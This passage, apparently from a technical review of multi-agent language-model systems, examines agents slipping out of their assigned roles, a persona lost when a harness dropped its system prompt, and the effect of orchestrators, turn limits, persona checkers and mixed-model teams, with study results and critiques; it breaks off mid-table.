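Eight of the nine reductions were statistically significant. The largest was 0.75 standard deviations, for GPT-4o-mini's answers about stress, but the reduction for Qwen's answers about motivation was only 0.11. The evidence is also weaker than 150 conversations per model suggests, because Luo and Laban set the temperature to zero. This makes a model pick its most probable token each time, so the three conversations for each persona were probably much alike.

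The effect on echoing was far larger. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the baseline history, depending on which models were talking, and in none with the projection for any of the nine pairings. The baseline rates are approximate because each is based on a sample of 50 conversations, but a fall from 82% to zero is too large to be explained by sampling error.

The model judge, Qwen-max, produced different results from the annotators. It still flagged echoing in 3% to 24% of the conversations that used the projection, depending on the pairing, with an average of 11%. Either the annotators missed a lot of echoing or the judge raised false alarms.

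Luo and Laban's validation of the judge on baseline conversations suggests that it raises false alarms. They report that 97.4% of its flags were correct, that it missed 14% of echoing cases, and that it agreed with the annotators 86.0% of the time. These figures are consistent only if about 86 of every 100 conversations in the sample contained echoing. In that case, the judge flagged 74 of those 86 and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 14, or one clean conversation in seven. At that rate, it would flag about as many conversations as it did for Qwen-max even if the projection had removed all the echoing. This estimate is rough because the sample contained so few clean conversations.

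The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of the human checking. According to the text, annotators read every conversation produced with the projection and a random 50 per pairing from the baseline. According to the caption of the results table, they checked only the conversations the judge had flagged. The caption can't be right about the baseline, because the human rate there is higher than the judge's in eight of nine pairings, and checking only flagged conversations could never raise the count.

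The conclusion about the projection hardly changes whichever description is true. If the annotators read only flagged conversations, they would have missed any echoing that the judge missed. But the judge finds 86% of real cases, so it would have flagged most of any echoing, and the annotators confirmed none. A larger worry is that the paper says the judge's verdicts were hidden from the annotators, but doesn't say whether the history format of each conversation was hidden too.

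### Were the labels to blame?

The size of the effect depends on the format of the baseline history, which the paper doesn't clearly specify. It describes the baseline as "a static text buffer", "a standard role-labeled dialogue prefix" and a shared transcript in "an absolute-role chat template", and it includes no sample of the model's input in either condition. At least two formats fit these descriptions.

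The first is the shared list described earlier, which always labels the client "user" and the responder "assistant". OpenAI's interface documentation says messages with the assistant label are presumed to come from the model, so a client given this list would plausibly continue as the responder.

The second possibility is a script in which each line begins with "Client:" or "Responder:". These labels are correct, but the agent has to know which speaker it is. The published client prompt includes "You are a real human with the persona described above" but never uses the word "client". In that case, adding the sentence "You are the Client" might achieve much of what the projection does.

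Luo and Laban's own explanation, a mismatch between label and speaker, fits the shared list better. Their published example also supports this explanation, because the client starts giving advice in its second message, too early for the system prompt's influence to have faded. If the baseline worked this way, the ablation compared a correct program with a faulty one. It shows how much damage wrong labels can do, but a developer who already keeps separate, correctly labelled lists should expect little or no gain from the projection.

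Even so, labels can't be the only cause. The baseline used the same format for every model, yet clients running on GPT-4o-mini echoed in 57–82% of conversations and those running on Qwen-Plus in 9–33%. Some models seem much more prone than others to echo when the labels are wrong.

The Salesforce experiments give stronger evidence that correct labels are not enough to prevent echoing in a negotiation. Shekkizhar and colleagues gave each agent its own history, with its own messages stored as "assistant", and customer agents still echoed in about 5% to 70% of completed deals.

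The type of conversation may explain much of the difference between the two studies. SPASM's clients mostly seek advice, so the closest match in the Salesforce experiments is the medical consultation, not the hotel booking. Most models, including GPT-4o, never echoed when playing patients, although GPT-4o echoed in 58% of car sales. SPASM's rate of zero is therefore roughly what we would expect with correct labels in a conversation about someone's problems. Sales add other triggers for echoing, such as the seller's formulaic closing lines, which the customer can copy even when the history is labelled correctly.

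The measurements also differ, since SPASM's zero comes from human readers and the Salesforce rates come from a model judge. SPASM's rates under its own judge are 3% to 24%, which would overlap with those of the steadier Salesforce models.

An experimenter could distinguish between these explanations by running the hotel negotiation twice, once with separate lists and once with a shared list that labels the customer's messages "user" for both agents. If echoing rose sharply with the shared list, labels would matter in negotiations too. The echoing that remained with separate lists would have to come from something else.

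### The agent that spoke of itself as someone else

Even with a correctly labelled history, an agent can also fall out of character if its system prompt goes missing. Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated such a case in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* Paul was a personal assistant that ran around the clock on Claude Opus 4.5 and talked to its user on Discord, a chat service. In February 2026, the user sent an ordinary greeting, and the agent referred to Paul as someone else and denied that it could send messages on Discord. When the user wrote "I'm reading you on Discord, mate", it went back to talking normally.

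Before the greeting, the agent had received a series of heartbeats, which are automatic messages that regularly prompt an agent to check whether anything needs doing. Fraile Navarro first suspected that these repetitive exchanges had gradually displaced the persona. But in 46 tests with the persona in the system prompt, including a word-for-word replay of the original conversation, the failure never occurred.

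Theaborted persona came from the harness, the software that runs the agent, which added the persona to the system prompt when it started a session but not when it resumed one. In a two-turn test, the system prompt shrank from 44,654 characters to 27,478, while the 21 earlier messages remained in place. From the second turn on, the agent was no longer instructed to be Paul, though its history still showed that it had been.

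Fraile Navarro reproduced this fault on purpose and varied what came before the user's greeting. A session failed if the agent treated Paul as someone else, did not recognise that it was on Discord, or answered the user with the code word meant for heartbeats.

| Persona in the system prompt | Before the user's message | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On every turn | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 0 of 20 sessions failed |
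| On the first turn only | 1 to 15 heartbeats | 37 of 40 sessions failed |
| On the first turn only | A conversation with the user, full of details about the persona | 0 of 20 treated Paul as someone else |

A single heartbeat produced a failure in ten out of ten sessions, and 15 heartbeats did no more harm than one, which is hard to explain as slow drift. Restoring the persona for the user's message prevented the failure in all ten sessions tested. In five other sessions, the agent treated Paul as a third party while the persona was missing and spoke as Paul again on the next turn, when the persona was back.

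The third row shows that history can maintain a persona for a while without the system prompt. Unlike a heartbeat, the conversation with the user involved a person, and it also contained much more about Paul, so it isn't clear what made the difference.

### Describing an identity without speaking as it

The failure was often invisible. In one test, the user's message left out the name "Paul", and none of ten agents without the persona in their system prompt said anything odd. When the user then asked who they were, all ten said they were Claude. So the name in the original greeting had revealed the change of identity rather than caused it.

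Correcting the agent didn't reliably help either. Only 13 of the 37 agents that had failed went back to normal conversation after the user corrected them. One of the others dismissed the correction as part of a conversation between the user and Paul, which it said was "not for me".

Fraile Navarro then asked agents that seemed to have recovered, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one of 18 answered as Paul, while all 17 agents that had kept the persona in their system prompt did so and also mentioned the underlying model. Among the 18, the typical reply was "I'm Claude." Thirteen did not accept Paul as themselves at all, and four answered as Claude but described Paul as a role or label, such as the bot's name. Fraile Navarro sorted the replies this way after coders disagreed about the original categories, but the original scoring gave nearly the same contrast, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17.

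Fraile Navarro therefore distinguishes an identity that is represented in the context from one that the agent enacts by speaking from it as "I". A quiz about Paul would test only whether his identity is represented. An agent could pass by using the earlier messages to describe Paul's habits and history, while still speaking as Claude. This failure is more basic than that of the simulated students who reported symptoms they no longer showed, because the students still answered as themselves.

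The experiments used one model and one kind of harness, so other models may keep a persona better or worse. They also don't show why the agents became Claude in particular. Fraile Navarro suggests that the agents fell back on the identity the model acquired in training. But the experiments ran on Claude Code, a coding tool whose own system prompt remained after the persona was gone and may have supplied that identity. Repeating the test with an empty system prompt would help distinguish between these explanations.

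### Saving and resuming agents

The software therefore has to save each agent's system prompt along with the conversation, and send that prompt with every request to the agent, including the first one after a pause. It should store the messages under the speakers' names, because the labels "user" and "assistant" are correct from only one agent's point of view.

Some interfaces make this mistake easy. With OpenAI's, a program can continue a stored conversation by giving the identifier of the last response, but the instructions sent with that response do not carry over. A programmer who sets an agent's role once in the instructions field will therefore lose it on the second turn, with no error message. OpenAI's guide *Conversation state* explains that a developer message in the first input does stay in the history, so a role set there would remain.

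Reading the chat is a poor way to check for this fault, because Paul's harness deleted the heartbeat code word from replies before showing them to the user. Of the 37 replies from failed sessions, it would have discarded nine and removed the telltale word from 19 others. Fraile Navarro found that the persona was missing by recording what the harness sent to the model. A developer can run the same check automatically each time an agent resumes.

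A negotiating agent needs more from its system prompt than a name. The hotel customer's prompt contains its $150 limit and its scoring rule, and the agent is not supposed to reveal either in conversation. If the software resumed that agent with only its messages, it might keep haggling in a convincing customer's voice without access to its spending limit.

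## Orchestrators, separate contexts and turn limits: from AutoGen to Anthropic's research system

An agent with its role in its system prompt and a correctly labelled history may still have to read dozens of messages from agents with other jobs. Suppose three agents are choosing a hotel for a company's 200-person conference. A researcher finds hotels, an analyst works out the costs and a reviewer criticises the proposal. How much they read of each other's work depends on the structure of the team, and adding an orchestrator may or may not reduce it.

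### A group chat with a manager

AutoGen, a framework that Wu, Bansal and colleagues introduced in 2023, includes a group chat run by a manager. The manager picks a speaker, sends that speaker's message to all the other agents and then picks the next speaker. To choose, it gives a language model the role descriptions and the conversation so far and asks which role should speak next. In the conference task, it might pick the researcher first and the analyst once there are prices to add up.

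This stops agents from speaking out of turn, but the manager doesn't control what they write. By the time the reviewer speaks, it has read everything the researcher wrote and may reply with its own list of hotels. A bad choice of speaker can also cause a role breach. If the team needs a total cost and the manager picks the researcher, the researcher has to do the analyst's sums or waste the turn.

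A group chat also gives each agent more of other agents' writing to imitate. If n agents speak equally often, the others write (n − 1)/n of the messages in an agent's history, or half in a pair and five-sixths in a group of six. But five partners with different writing styles may set a less consistent example than one.

In a pilot test on 12 tasks, Wu and colleagues found that agents solved more tasks when speakers were chosen by role than by the task alone. They did not measure whether the speakers then kept to their roles.

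### A plan and a progress record

Magentic-One, which Fourney, Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft presented in 2024, has an orchestrator that also tells each agent what to do. It first writes down the known facts, the facts the team still has to find, and a plan. After every step, it records whether the task is complete, whether the agents are repeating themselves, and whether they are making progress. It also records which agent should act next and what instruction to give it. For example, it might tell the analyst, "Add up the room and catering costs for these three hotels."

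If the work stalls more than twice, the orchestrator considers what went wrong, rewrites the plan and restarts the team. The software then clears the agents' histories, so if the reviewer had started listing hotels, the agents could no longer copy that slip. Between restarts, though, the agents still receive each other's messages. The progress record also doesn't track whether agents keep to their roles, so a reviewer finding a good hotel would count as progress.

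Fourney and colleagues replaced this orchestrator with a simple manager that only picked the next speaker. Performance on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, fell by 31%. The comparison measures task success. The change removed the plan, the progress checks and the instructions together, so the result can't show which of them mattered.

### Separate contexts

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a lead agent that plans the research and writes a brief for each of several subagents. The subagents work in parallel, each in its own context window, and return condensed findings. For the conference, one subagent might look into hotels, another into flights and a third into guests' reviews. Each has its own brief and the pages it finds, but nothing from the other subagents.

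This guards against imitation much better than a group chat does, because an agent can't copy text it never receives. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) adds that such a subagent ends once it has returned its result, so it can't carry a slip into another job. The guide also describes teams whose workers stay active across many tasks and build up knowledge of their area, but these workers also keep their own past lapses in their histories.

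Isolating the subagents doesn't give them different voices. They usually run on the same model, and Wang and colleagues found that their GPT-5 agents used much the same wording even when they had never talked to each other.

Isolated agents can also end up doing the same job. When Anthropic's lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. This happened because the instructions didn't divide the work and the subagents couldn't see the overlap, not because one subagent imitated another. Anthropic then had the lead agent specify each subagent's goal, output format, sources and limits.

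A team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test, which didn't measure whether the agents kept to their roles. Such teams use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and on a separate browsing test the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Much of the gain may therefore come from reading more pages.

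### Decisions lost between agents

In the same month, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued against such teams in his essay *Don't Build Multi-Agents*. *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes its two principles: agents should share their context, including full records of their work and not just single messages, and every action involves unstated decisions, which produce bad results when they conflict.

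In Yan's example, which Biweekly Engineering's *The Case Against Multi-Agents* also discusses, agents build a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One subagent draws a background that looks like Super Mario, another makes a bird that doesn't match it, and the lead agent has to combine the two. In the conference task, the hotel subagent might assume a stay of two nights and the flight subagent a stay of three. Both have kept their roles and their reports look fine, but the budget is wrong. If the summaries leave out the assumed dates, the lead agent can't spot the conflict.

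Yan therefore recommended a single agent that does all the work and keeps one continuous history. When that history grows too long, another model compresses it to the key events and decisions.

When agents have distinct roles, sharing full records gives each one far more of its partners' text to imitate, a drawback the essay doesn't address. A reasonable compromise would be to share a list of decisions, such as "200 guests, two nights, at most $150 a room", which gives the next agent what it needs without the previous agent's wording. A summary alone may not restore a lost persona, since compacting coding sessions did not. But in those sessions the same agent carried on, whereas a subagent starts with a new system prompt and no history.

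The two companies disagreed less than the essay's title suggests. Anthropic wrote that its design is poorly suited to tasks where all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, including most coding. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, read both posts as attempts to get the right context to each agent. In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that important details are often lost after several handoffs through an orchestrator, but it still recommended starting with a lead agent and subagents for most uses.

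Cognition also revised its position in April 2026 and announced that it had built a few multi-agent workflows into Devin. According to gu-log, a technology blog, only one agent in these workflows makes changes, while the others give advice. This rule prevents conflicting edits and clearly separates the agents' roles. Software can enforce it by giving only one agent permission to write files.

One of the advisers is a reviewer that starts with a clean context, which departs from the earlier advice to share full records. ZenML's *Multi Agent Systems in Production Code Generation and Review at Scale* reports that this reviewer finds an average of two bugs per proposed code change, 58% of them severe. A reviewer that hasn't read the programmer's reasoning should be less likely to adopt the programmer's point of view, and the bug counts are consistent with that but don't test it.

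### Central and decentralised teams compared

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested the structures under more equal conditions. The study ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as single agents and as teams, with the same tools, prompts and total budget. Some teams had an orchestrator, some were peers who debated, and some were independent agents whose results were joined by a program. The table shows the single agent's success rate and each team's change relative to it.

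| Task | Single agent | Orchestrator | Debating peers | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +74.5% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work with 16 tools | 62.9% | −1.2% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −3.1% | −5.4% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −41.5% | −70.0% |

On a sixth task, work at a computer's command line, the orchestrated teams did 19.2% worse than a single agent.

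Financial analysis divides naturally among agents because one can read the news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Crafting a wall in Minecraft has no such natural division. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. An orchestrated team gave the recipe to one agent, the crafting to another and the inventory to a third, even though every agent could already see the inventory.

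The results broadly support both companies' view that teams of agents help little with coding, but the small losses on software repair are weak evidence because each configuration attempted only 20 problems. The equal budget also helps explain why an orchestrator added almost nothing on web research, where Anthropic had reported a large gain. Anthropic's subagents increased the total amount of reading, while those of Kim and colleagues had to share a fixed amount.

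Teams of agents rarely helped when a single agent already solved more than about 45% of a task. The models tested date from 2025, so newer ones may exceed that level on many of these tasks.

One of Kim and colleagues' results counts against Yan's argument. They counted context omissions, in which an agent fails to use a fact that it or the team has already established. The rates were 15.8–25.2% with a single agent, 11.2% with debating peers and 8.3% with an orchestrator. If handoffs lose more context than they save, the teams should have had higher rates than the single agent. Perhaps the orchestrator's summaries also keep important facts from being overlooked in a long history.

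The study did not measure role keeping. One of its closest measures is the rate of coordination failures, which was 1.8% with an orchestrator and 3.2% among peers. These failures include conflicts over who does which task, but also misread messages and outdated information.

The other measure is redundancy, which the paper defines in one place as the similarity of the agents' outputs and in another as the share of subtasks that several agents performed. It was 0.41 with an orchestrator, 0.50 among debating peers and 0.48 among independent agents. Conversation seems to have added little to the overlap, since the independent agents never exchanged messages and still scored almost as high as the peers. The orchestrator probably reduced redundancy by giving the agents different subtasks rather than by keeping them from imitating each other.

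Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, compared five structures on forecasting. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the probability of 100 events, such as election results and price movements, from market data and without web search. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% for an event that happens scores 0.09, and lower is better. The score can be split into

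B = UNC + REL − RES,

where UNC is the uncertainty of the questions themselves (0.249 here), REL is the calibration error, and RES is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't.

| Structure | Brier score | REL | RES | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three stages in sequence | 0.153 | 0.013 | 0.109 | $0.36 |
| Independent agents, averaged | 0.159 | 0.020 | 0.110 | $0.10 |
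| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | 0.025 | 0.112 | $0.31 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 0.020 | 0.100 | $0.23 |
| Discussion until agreement | 0.181 | 0.026 | 0.094 | $0.10 |

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov had predicted that an orchestrator would improve calibration, but the orchestrator had the second-highest calibration error in their test. It did about as well as simple averaging and cost three times as much. However, web search was switched off, so the orchestrator's specialists had no separate sources to explore, and the test left out the main advantage of Anthropic's design.

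The agents that read each other's forecasts had the worst scores, and those that had to agree were the least able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Both results are consistent with a loss of independence. But none of the ten pairwise differences between structures was statistically significant in the standard tests, and the researchers estimate that it would take about 500 questions to confirm that forced agreement does worse.

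Both studies measured results rather than whether agents kept their roles, and no published experiment appears to isolate the effect of an orchestrator on role keeping. A suitable test would run the conference team twice with the same models, system prompts and orchestrator instructions. In one version every agent would receive all the messages, and in the other only the orchestrator would. A judge could then count the turns in which an agent did another's job. Comparing the version with shared messages to an ordinary group chat would show the effect of the orchestrator's instructions alone.

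### Turn limits

A turn limit protects roles by ending a conversation before an agent slips out of its role or the slip spreads. CAMEL's limit of 40 messages served mainly to stop endless loops and control costs. A limit would often have to be much lower to prevent role loss. In the Salesforce negotiations, echoing began around turn 7.6, when the agents were close to a deal, so a limit low enough to prevent most echoing would also have prevented many sales.

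Splitting the work into several short conversations, as ChatDev does, avoids some of that drawback and keeps a slip in one conversation from carrying over to the next. Splitting helps more if the risk of a slip rises as a conversation goes on, because each new conversation starts at the lower risk.

The best-known evidence on discussion length comes from *Multi-Agent Large Language Models for Conversational Task-Solving* (Becker, 2024). Three agents running on Llama 3 70B discussed each problem until they agreed or had completed seven rounds. Becker also gave the same problems to a single model, which helps separate the effect of a long discussion from the effect of a hard question.

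| Task and method | Agreed in 1 round | 2–3 rounds | 4 or more rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical questions, single model | 82.9 | 79.1 | 76.5 |
| Ethical questions, team | 93.5 | 86.5 | 47.1 |
| Strategic questions, single model | 57.8 | 56.9 | 44.6 |
| Strategic questions, team | 62.2 | 62.8 | 69.1 |
| Translation, single model | 38.1 | 38.1 | 36.6 |
| Translation, team | 34.8 | 23.8 | 21.0 |

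The questions are scored by the percentage answered correctly, and the translations by their overlap with a reference translation. Translations were worse when discussions were long, although the single model did only slightly worse on those sentences. On strategic questions, which require several steps of reasoning, the team did best in the longest discussions. A limit of three rounds might have cut off the most useful discussions on these questions.

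Becker calls the drop on ethical questions "alignment collapse". The drop may rest on as few as 17 cases, since 8 and 13 correct answers out of 17 would give 47.1% and 76.5%. Comparison with a single model also adjusts only partly for difficulty, because a question on which three experts can't agree may be hard for a team in ways that a single model's score doesn't reflect.

None of this directly tests a turn limit, since most discussions ended when the agents agreed. A direct test would stop the same discussions after each round and compare the drafts. Becker measured the agents' answers but not whether they kept their expert roles, so the results are only weak evidence about roles.

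Becker's results also suggest that a turn limit should depend on which messages the agents can see. Teams agreed after an average of 4.8 messages when everyone read every message, and after 7.0 when each agent's messages reached only the next agent. Scores were similar on most tasks. A developer who isolates the agents but keeps the old limit may stop them before they finish.

MAST lists stopping too soon as a separate type of failure. When one agent writes and another checks in a loop, Anthropic recommends combining a limit with a fallback, such as handing the work to a person or returning the best attempt with caveats. The conference team could return full costs for two hotels and mark the third as unchecked.

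Anthropic also suggests stopping when several cycles have produced nothing new. This ends fruitless loops without cutting off useful work, but it does little to keep agents in their roles. If the reviewer keeps finding hotels instead of reviewing, the conversation continues because the team is still producing new results.

### Supervisors that check personas

An orchestrator can protect roles more directly by checking them. *CGMI* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) simulates a school class with a teacher, five students and several supporting agents, all running on GPT-3.5. One supporting agent decides when the lesson moves on. Before each turn, another checks whether the speaker still has its personality and compares that personality with what the speaker is about to say.

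Each persona is a tree of scores. The main branches are the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion, each with five narrower traits beneath it. The checker picks a few of the Big Five at random and tests whether the agent can state its scores for them correctly. If it can, the checker tests some of the narrower traits beneath them. After any mistake, the checker gives the agent the correct scores for all the selected traits.

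Testing only a sample of traits saves space in the context window, but one test can easily miss a lapse. If the agent has forgotten one of five broad traits and the checker tests two, the checker has a 40% chance of testing the forgotten one. If it then tests two of the ten narrower traits beneath them, its chance of finding a particular forgotten trait is 2/5 × 2/10, or 8%. Repeating the test at every turn catches most lapses eventually, but this takes many more model calls.

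A memory test also has the same weakness as the ADHD questionnaires, since an agent can recite its scores and still not show the traits. Comparing the personality with the planned message is more promising because it tests what the agent is about to say. Anthropic warns that a checker told only to judge whether work is good will approve almost anything, so a supervisor of roles needs specific criteria, such as "The reviewer may reject a hotel but not propose one."

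Even a reliable check won't necessarily keep a persona stable. In Abdulhai and colleagues' study, simulated patients lost their symptoms even though the software regenerated out-of-role replies. A supervisor also has to allow for legitimate change. In Shi and colleagues' class, a student called Emily is nervous about quadratic equations in the first lesson, but in the second the teacher praises her for no longer fearing mathematics. A supervisor that restored her anxiety would keep her persona constant but undo what she had learned.

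## Mixed-model teams: whether different models stay more distinct

Most of the techniques described so far change what an agent reads, what it has to write or when it speaks. A developer can also run the agents on different models, in the hope that different training has given them different habits and errors. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, argues that copies of one model share their training data, learned preferences and ways of reasoning, so giving them different roles changes less than it seems to. The similar wording of Wang and colleagues' GPT-5 agents fits that argument.

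Mixing models could reduce role failures, make voices or positions more distinct, and produce more correct answers, but one of these benefits doesn't guarantee another. If two models name different cities as the capital of Australia, for example, their positions are distinct but at least one is wrong.

### Role failures depend on which model plays which part

Luo and Laban paired three models in every combination of client and responder. The table shows how often human annotators found echoing with the baseline history, which the software had not relabelled for each agent.

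| Client's model | With GPT-4o-mini as responder | With DeepSeek-V3.2 as responder | With Qwen-Plus as responder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82% | 63% | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12% | 41% | 24% |
| Qwen-Plus | 9% | 33% | 19% |

On average, same-model pairs echoed in 47% of conversations and mixed pairs in 33%. The comparison is balanced, since each model played the client and the responder equally often in both groups. But the gap depends almost entirely on GPT-4o-mini. Among pairs that used only DeepSeek and Qwen, same-model pairs averaged 30% and mixed pairs 28.5%.

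The choice of client model mattered far more than whether the two models differed. GPT-4o-mini clients echoed in 63% of conversations when DeepSeek advised them, but when the two models swapped roles the rate was 12%. A developer with these models would gain most by keeping GPT-4o-mini out of the client's role. Mixing models may even have increased echoing by Qwen clients, whose rate was 19% with another copy of Qwen and 33% with DeepSeek, though with samples of 50 conversations that difference could be chance. The rate for DeepSeek clients fell from 41% with another copy of DeepSeek to 12% with GPT-4o-mini, a drop too large to be chance.

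With the relabelled history, the annotators found no echoing in any pairing, so mixing models could not reduce it further. But mixing did not prevent echoing in the negotiations studied by Shekkizhar and colleagues, where rates reached 70% even though many pairs combined different models.

### Voices start apart and move closer

Luo and Laban report that same-model pairs produce more compact and better separated personas, but this holds only when GPT-4o-mini plays the client. In that case, the conversation most similar to a given one had a client with the same persona 96% of the time when the responder was also GPT-4o-mini, and 50% of the time when it was DeepSeek. When DeepSeek played the client, the figure was 92% with another DeepSeek as the responder and 99% with GPT-4o-mini.

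The responder's model explains the results better. With GPT-4o-mini as responder, the silhouette score, which measures how well personas cluster, was between 0.60 and 0.68 for all three clients. With DeepSeek as responder it was between 0.10 and 0.39.

Neither measure shows whether the two speakers in a mixed pair sound different, because both use only the client's messages and compare them across conversations. If an anxious accountant and her adviser write in the same style, her messages may still most closely match those from her other conversations.

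In Ko and Geiping's 20-turn debates, one agent supported a proposal such as free college and the other opposed it. Across 17 mixed pairings, the two models' final messages were on average 23.6% closer together than when each model debated a copy of itself. The distance between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano shrank by 68.0%, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up very slightly further apart.

Different models therefore kept about three-quarters of their initial difference. Two copies of the same model start with no such difference, so a mixed pair probably still ends up more distinct. But Ko and Geiping don't report how far apart two copies were when they argued opposite sides, which a developer would need to know to compare the two setups.

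They also estimated how far each model moved towards its partner. If s_A and s_B are the vectors of the models' final messages after debating their own copies, and m_A is A's final message after debating B, the pull on A is

α = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|².

A value of 0 means that A did not move towards B, and 1 means that A moved all the way to B's usual position along the line between them. Claude Haiku had the lowest average, 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, 0.67, although it had only one partner.

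These values probably overstate the influence. They average about 0.46, which would mean each model moved almost halfway toward the other, but the distance between them shrank by only a quarter. One reason is that s_A appears in both factors of the product. Suppose A usually ends at (0, 0), but its debate with a copy happened to end at (0, 5), while B's ended at (5, 0). If B then has no influence on A, and A ends at (0, 0) as usual, α is still 25/50 = 0.5. Ko and Geiping estimated the effect of such ordinary variation on sideways movement, but not on the pull. Contraction is the safer measure because the variation affects both of the distances it compares.

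Ratings by a model judge also suggest that models with different voices can pick up each other's habits. Claude Haiku often comments on the conversation itself, and its partners did this more with it than with copies of themselves. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 3.5 made their partners more flattering.

Voice and position did not always change together. In Grok's debates, the two sides' messages became similar but their stated positions remained different. But GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes became more supportive of it. The agents reported these positions themselves in questionnaires, which can miss changes in behaviour, as the simulated students showed.

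### More disagreement on questions of value

The clearest evidence for mixing models is about the positions agents take. Sela ran 120 simulated policy deliberations, some on how to balance family preservation with child safety and the others on how to make city housing affordable. In each, three agents argued for one option each over three rounds. Seven evaluators, each assigned a value perspective such as security, risk tolerance or simplicity, then read the debate and ranked the options without seeing each other's rankings.

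In the single-model version, every agent ran on Mistral-7B. In the mixed version, each evaluator ran on a different model with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the debaters used three of those models. The evaluators' instructions were the same in both versions, so the comparison separates the effect of the models from that of the personas better than studies that vary both.

Sela measured how strongly the first-choice votes concentrated on one option. If the leading option gets m of the seven votes, the concentration is

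(m − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3),

which is 1 when the vote is unanimous and would be 0 if it were perfectly even. (The published formula rounds 7/3 down to 2, but the published scores use the unrounded value.) The last two columns of the table convert the average scores back into votes.

| Question | Concentration, one model | Concentration, mixed | Votes for leader, one model | Votes for leader, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
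| Child welfare | 70.9% | 46.1% | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Housing | 46.0% | 22.9% | 4.5 | 3.4 |

The drops of 25 and 23 percentage points amount to about one vote in seven, which was enough to change the outcome on housing. Public housing won 23 of the 25 single-model runs, while the 35 mixed runs produced 15 wins for rent control, 12 for public housing, 3 for deregulation and 5 ties. On child welfare, an intensive support programme won all 25 single-model runs and 32 of the 35 mixed ones.

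A low concentration doesn't prove that the evaluators argued from their assigned values. Seven evaluators voting at random would average about 29%, so the mixed housing panels spread their votes more evenly than chance would. Their votes weren't random, since the pragmatist cast 91% of its votes for public housing. But the pragmatist always ran on the same model in the mixed panels, so either the model or the role could explain this consistency.

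Of the three evaluators assigned the security perspective, Gemma2-9B argued from security consistently, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B often drifted into arguing from performance. Such drift can make a panel's votes more diverse, even though it means an evaluator has partly left its role. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the evaluators' reasoning and judged that both sides had argued faithfully from their values in only about half of the comparisons between opposed perspectives.

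Mistral-7B was also the only model that Sela tested in a single-model panel, and a panel of another model might have disagreed more. Sela chose a model for each perspective partly by counting words such as "safety" in its answers, so matching models to perspectives may account for some of the effect. Running a single-model panel with each of the seven models, and shuffling the models among the perspectives, would distinguish these explanations.

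The evaluators never talked to each other, so the experiment shows that different models differ at the start but doesn't show whether they stay different in conversation. In an earlier version, Sela showed evaluators summaries of each other's critiques and asked them to reconsider. They tended to switch to whichever option nobody had criticised. Even one relevant counter-argument could make these small models give up their position entirely.

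### Few gains in correct answers

When a question has a right answer, mixing models can help by making their errors less correlated. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 70% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, a majority vote is also right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the vote is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3).

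But mixing models usually means adding a weaker one. If errors are independent, a majority vote among one agent that is right 90% of the time and two that are right 60% of the time is correct 79.2% of the time, so the strongest agent would do better alone.

*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared mixed and single-model teams in three forms of debate, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In an open debate, agents revise their answers after reading each other's. In an adversarial debate, one agent has to contradict another. In the third form, each agent uses a different reasoning method. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

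| Debate and type of question | Worst single-model team | Mixed team | Best single-model team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, text | 63.6 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Adversarial, text | 45.9 | 62.4 | 66.2 |
| Different methods, text | 54.1 | 66.3 | 67.0 |
| Open, images | 29.3 | 61.9 | 62.6 |
| Adversarial, images | 27.3 | 49.6 | 46.0 |
| Different methods, images | 26.3 | 58.3 | 63.2 |

The mixed team beat the best single-model team once and tied once. The win is doubtful because, in the benchmark's main results, a team of Qwen2.5-VL-7B agents averages 49.5% with the same method on the same three image datasets, almost exactly the mixed team's score. Going by those main results, no mixed team beats the best single-model team by as much as one point.

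Every mixed team far outperformed the worst single-model team, so mixing can protect a developer who can't test the models first from a bad choice. Li and colleagues conclude that different models don't necessarily reason in different ways, although weaker members would also explain why the mixed teams gained so little.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found larger losses. Each team had ten agents, five on each of two models, and answered difficult mathematics problems (GSM-Hard) or university-level multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard) in three rounds. The agents either read each other's answers or only rechecked their own, and a vote decided the result. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

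| Team and questions | Debate, mixed | Debate, best single model | Rechecking, mixed | Rechecking, best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Llama, mathematics | 33.7 | 58.8 | 35.0 | 61.0 |
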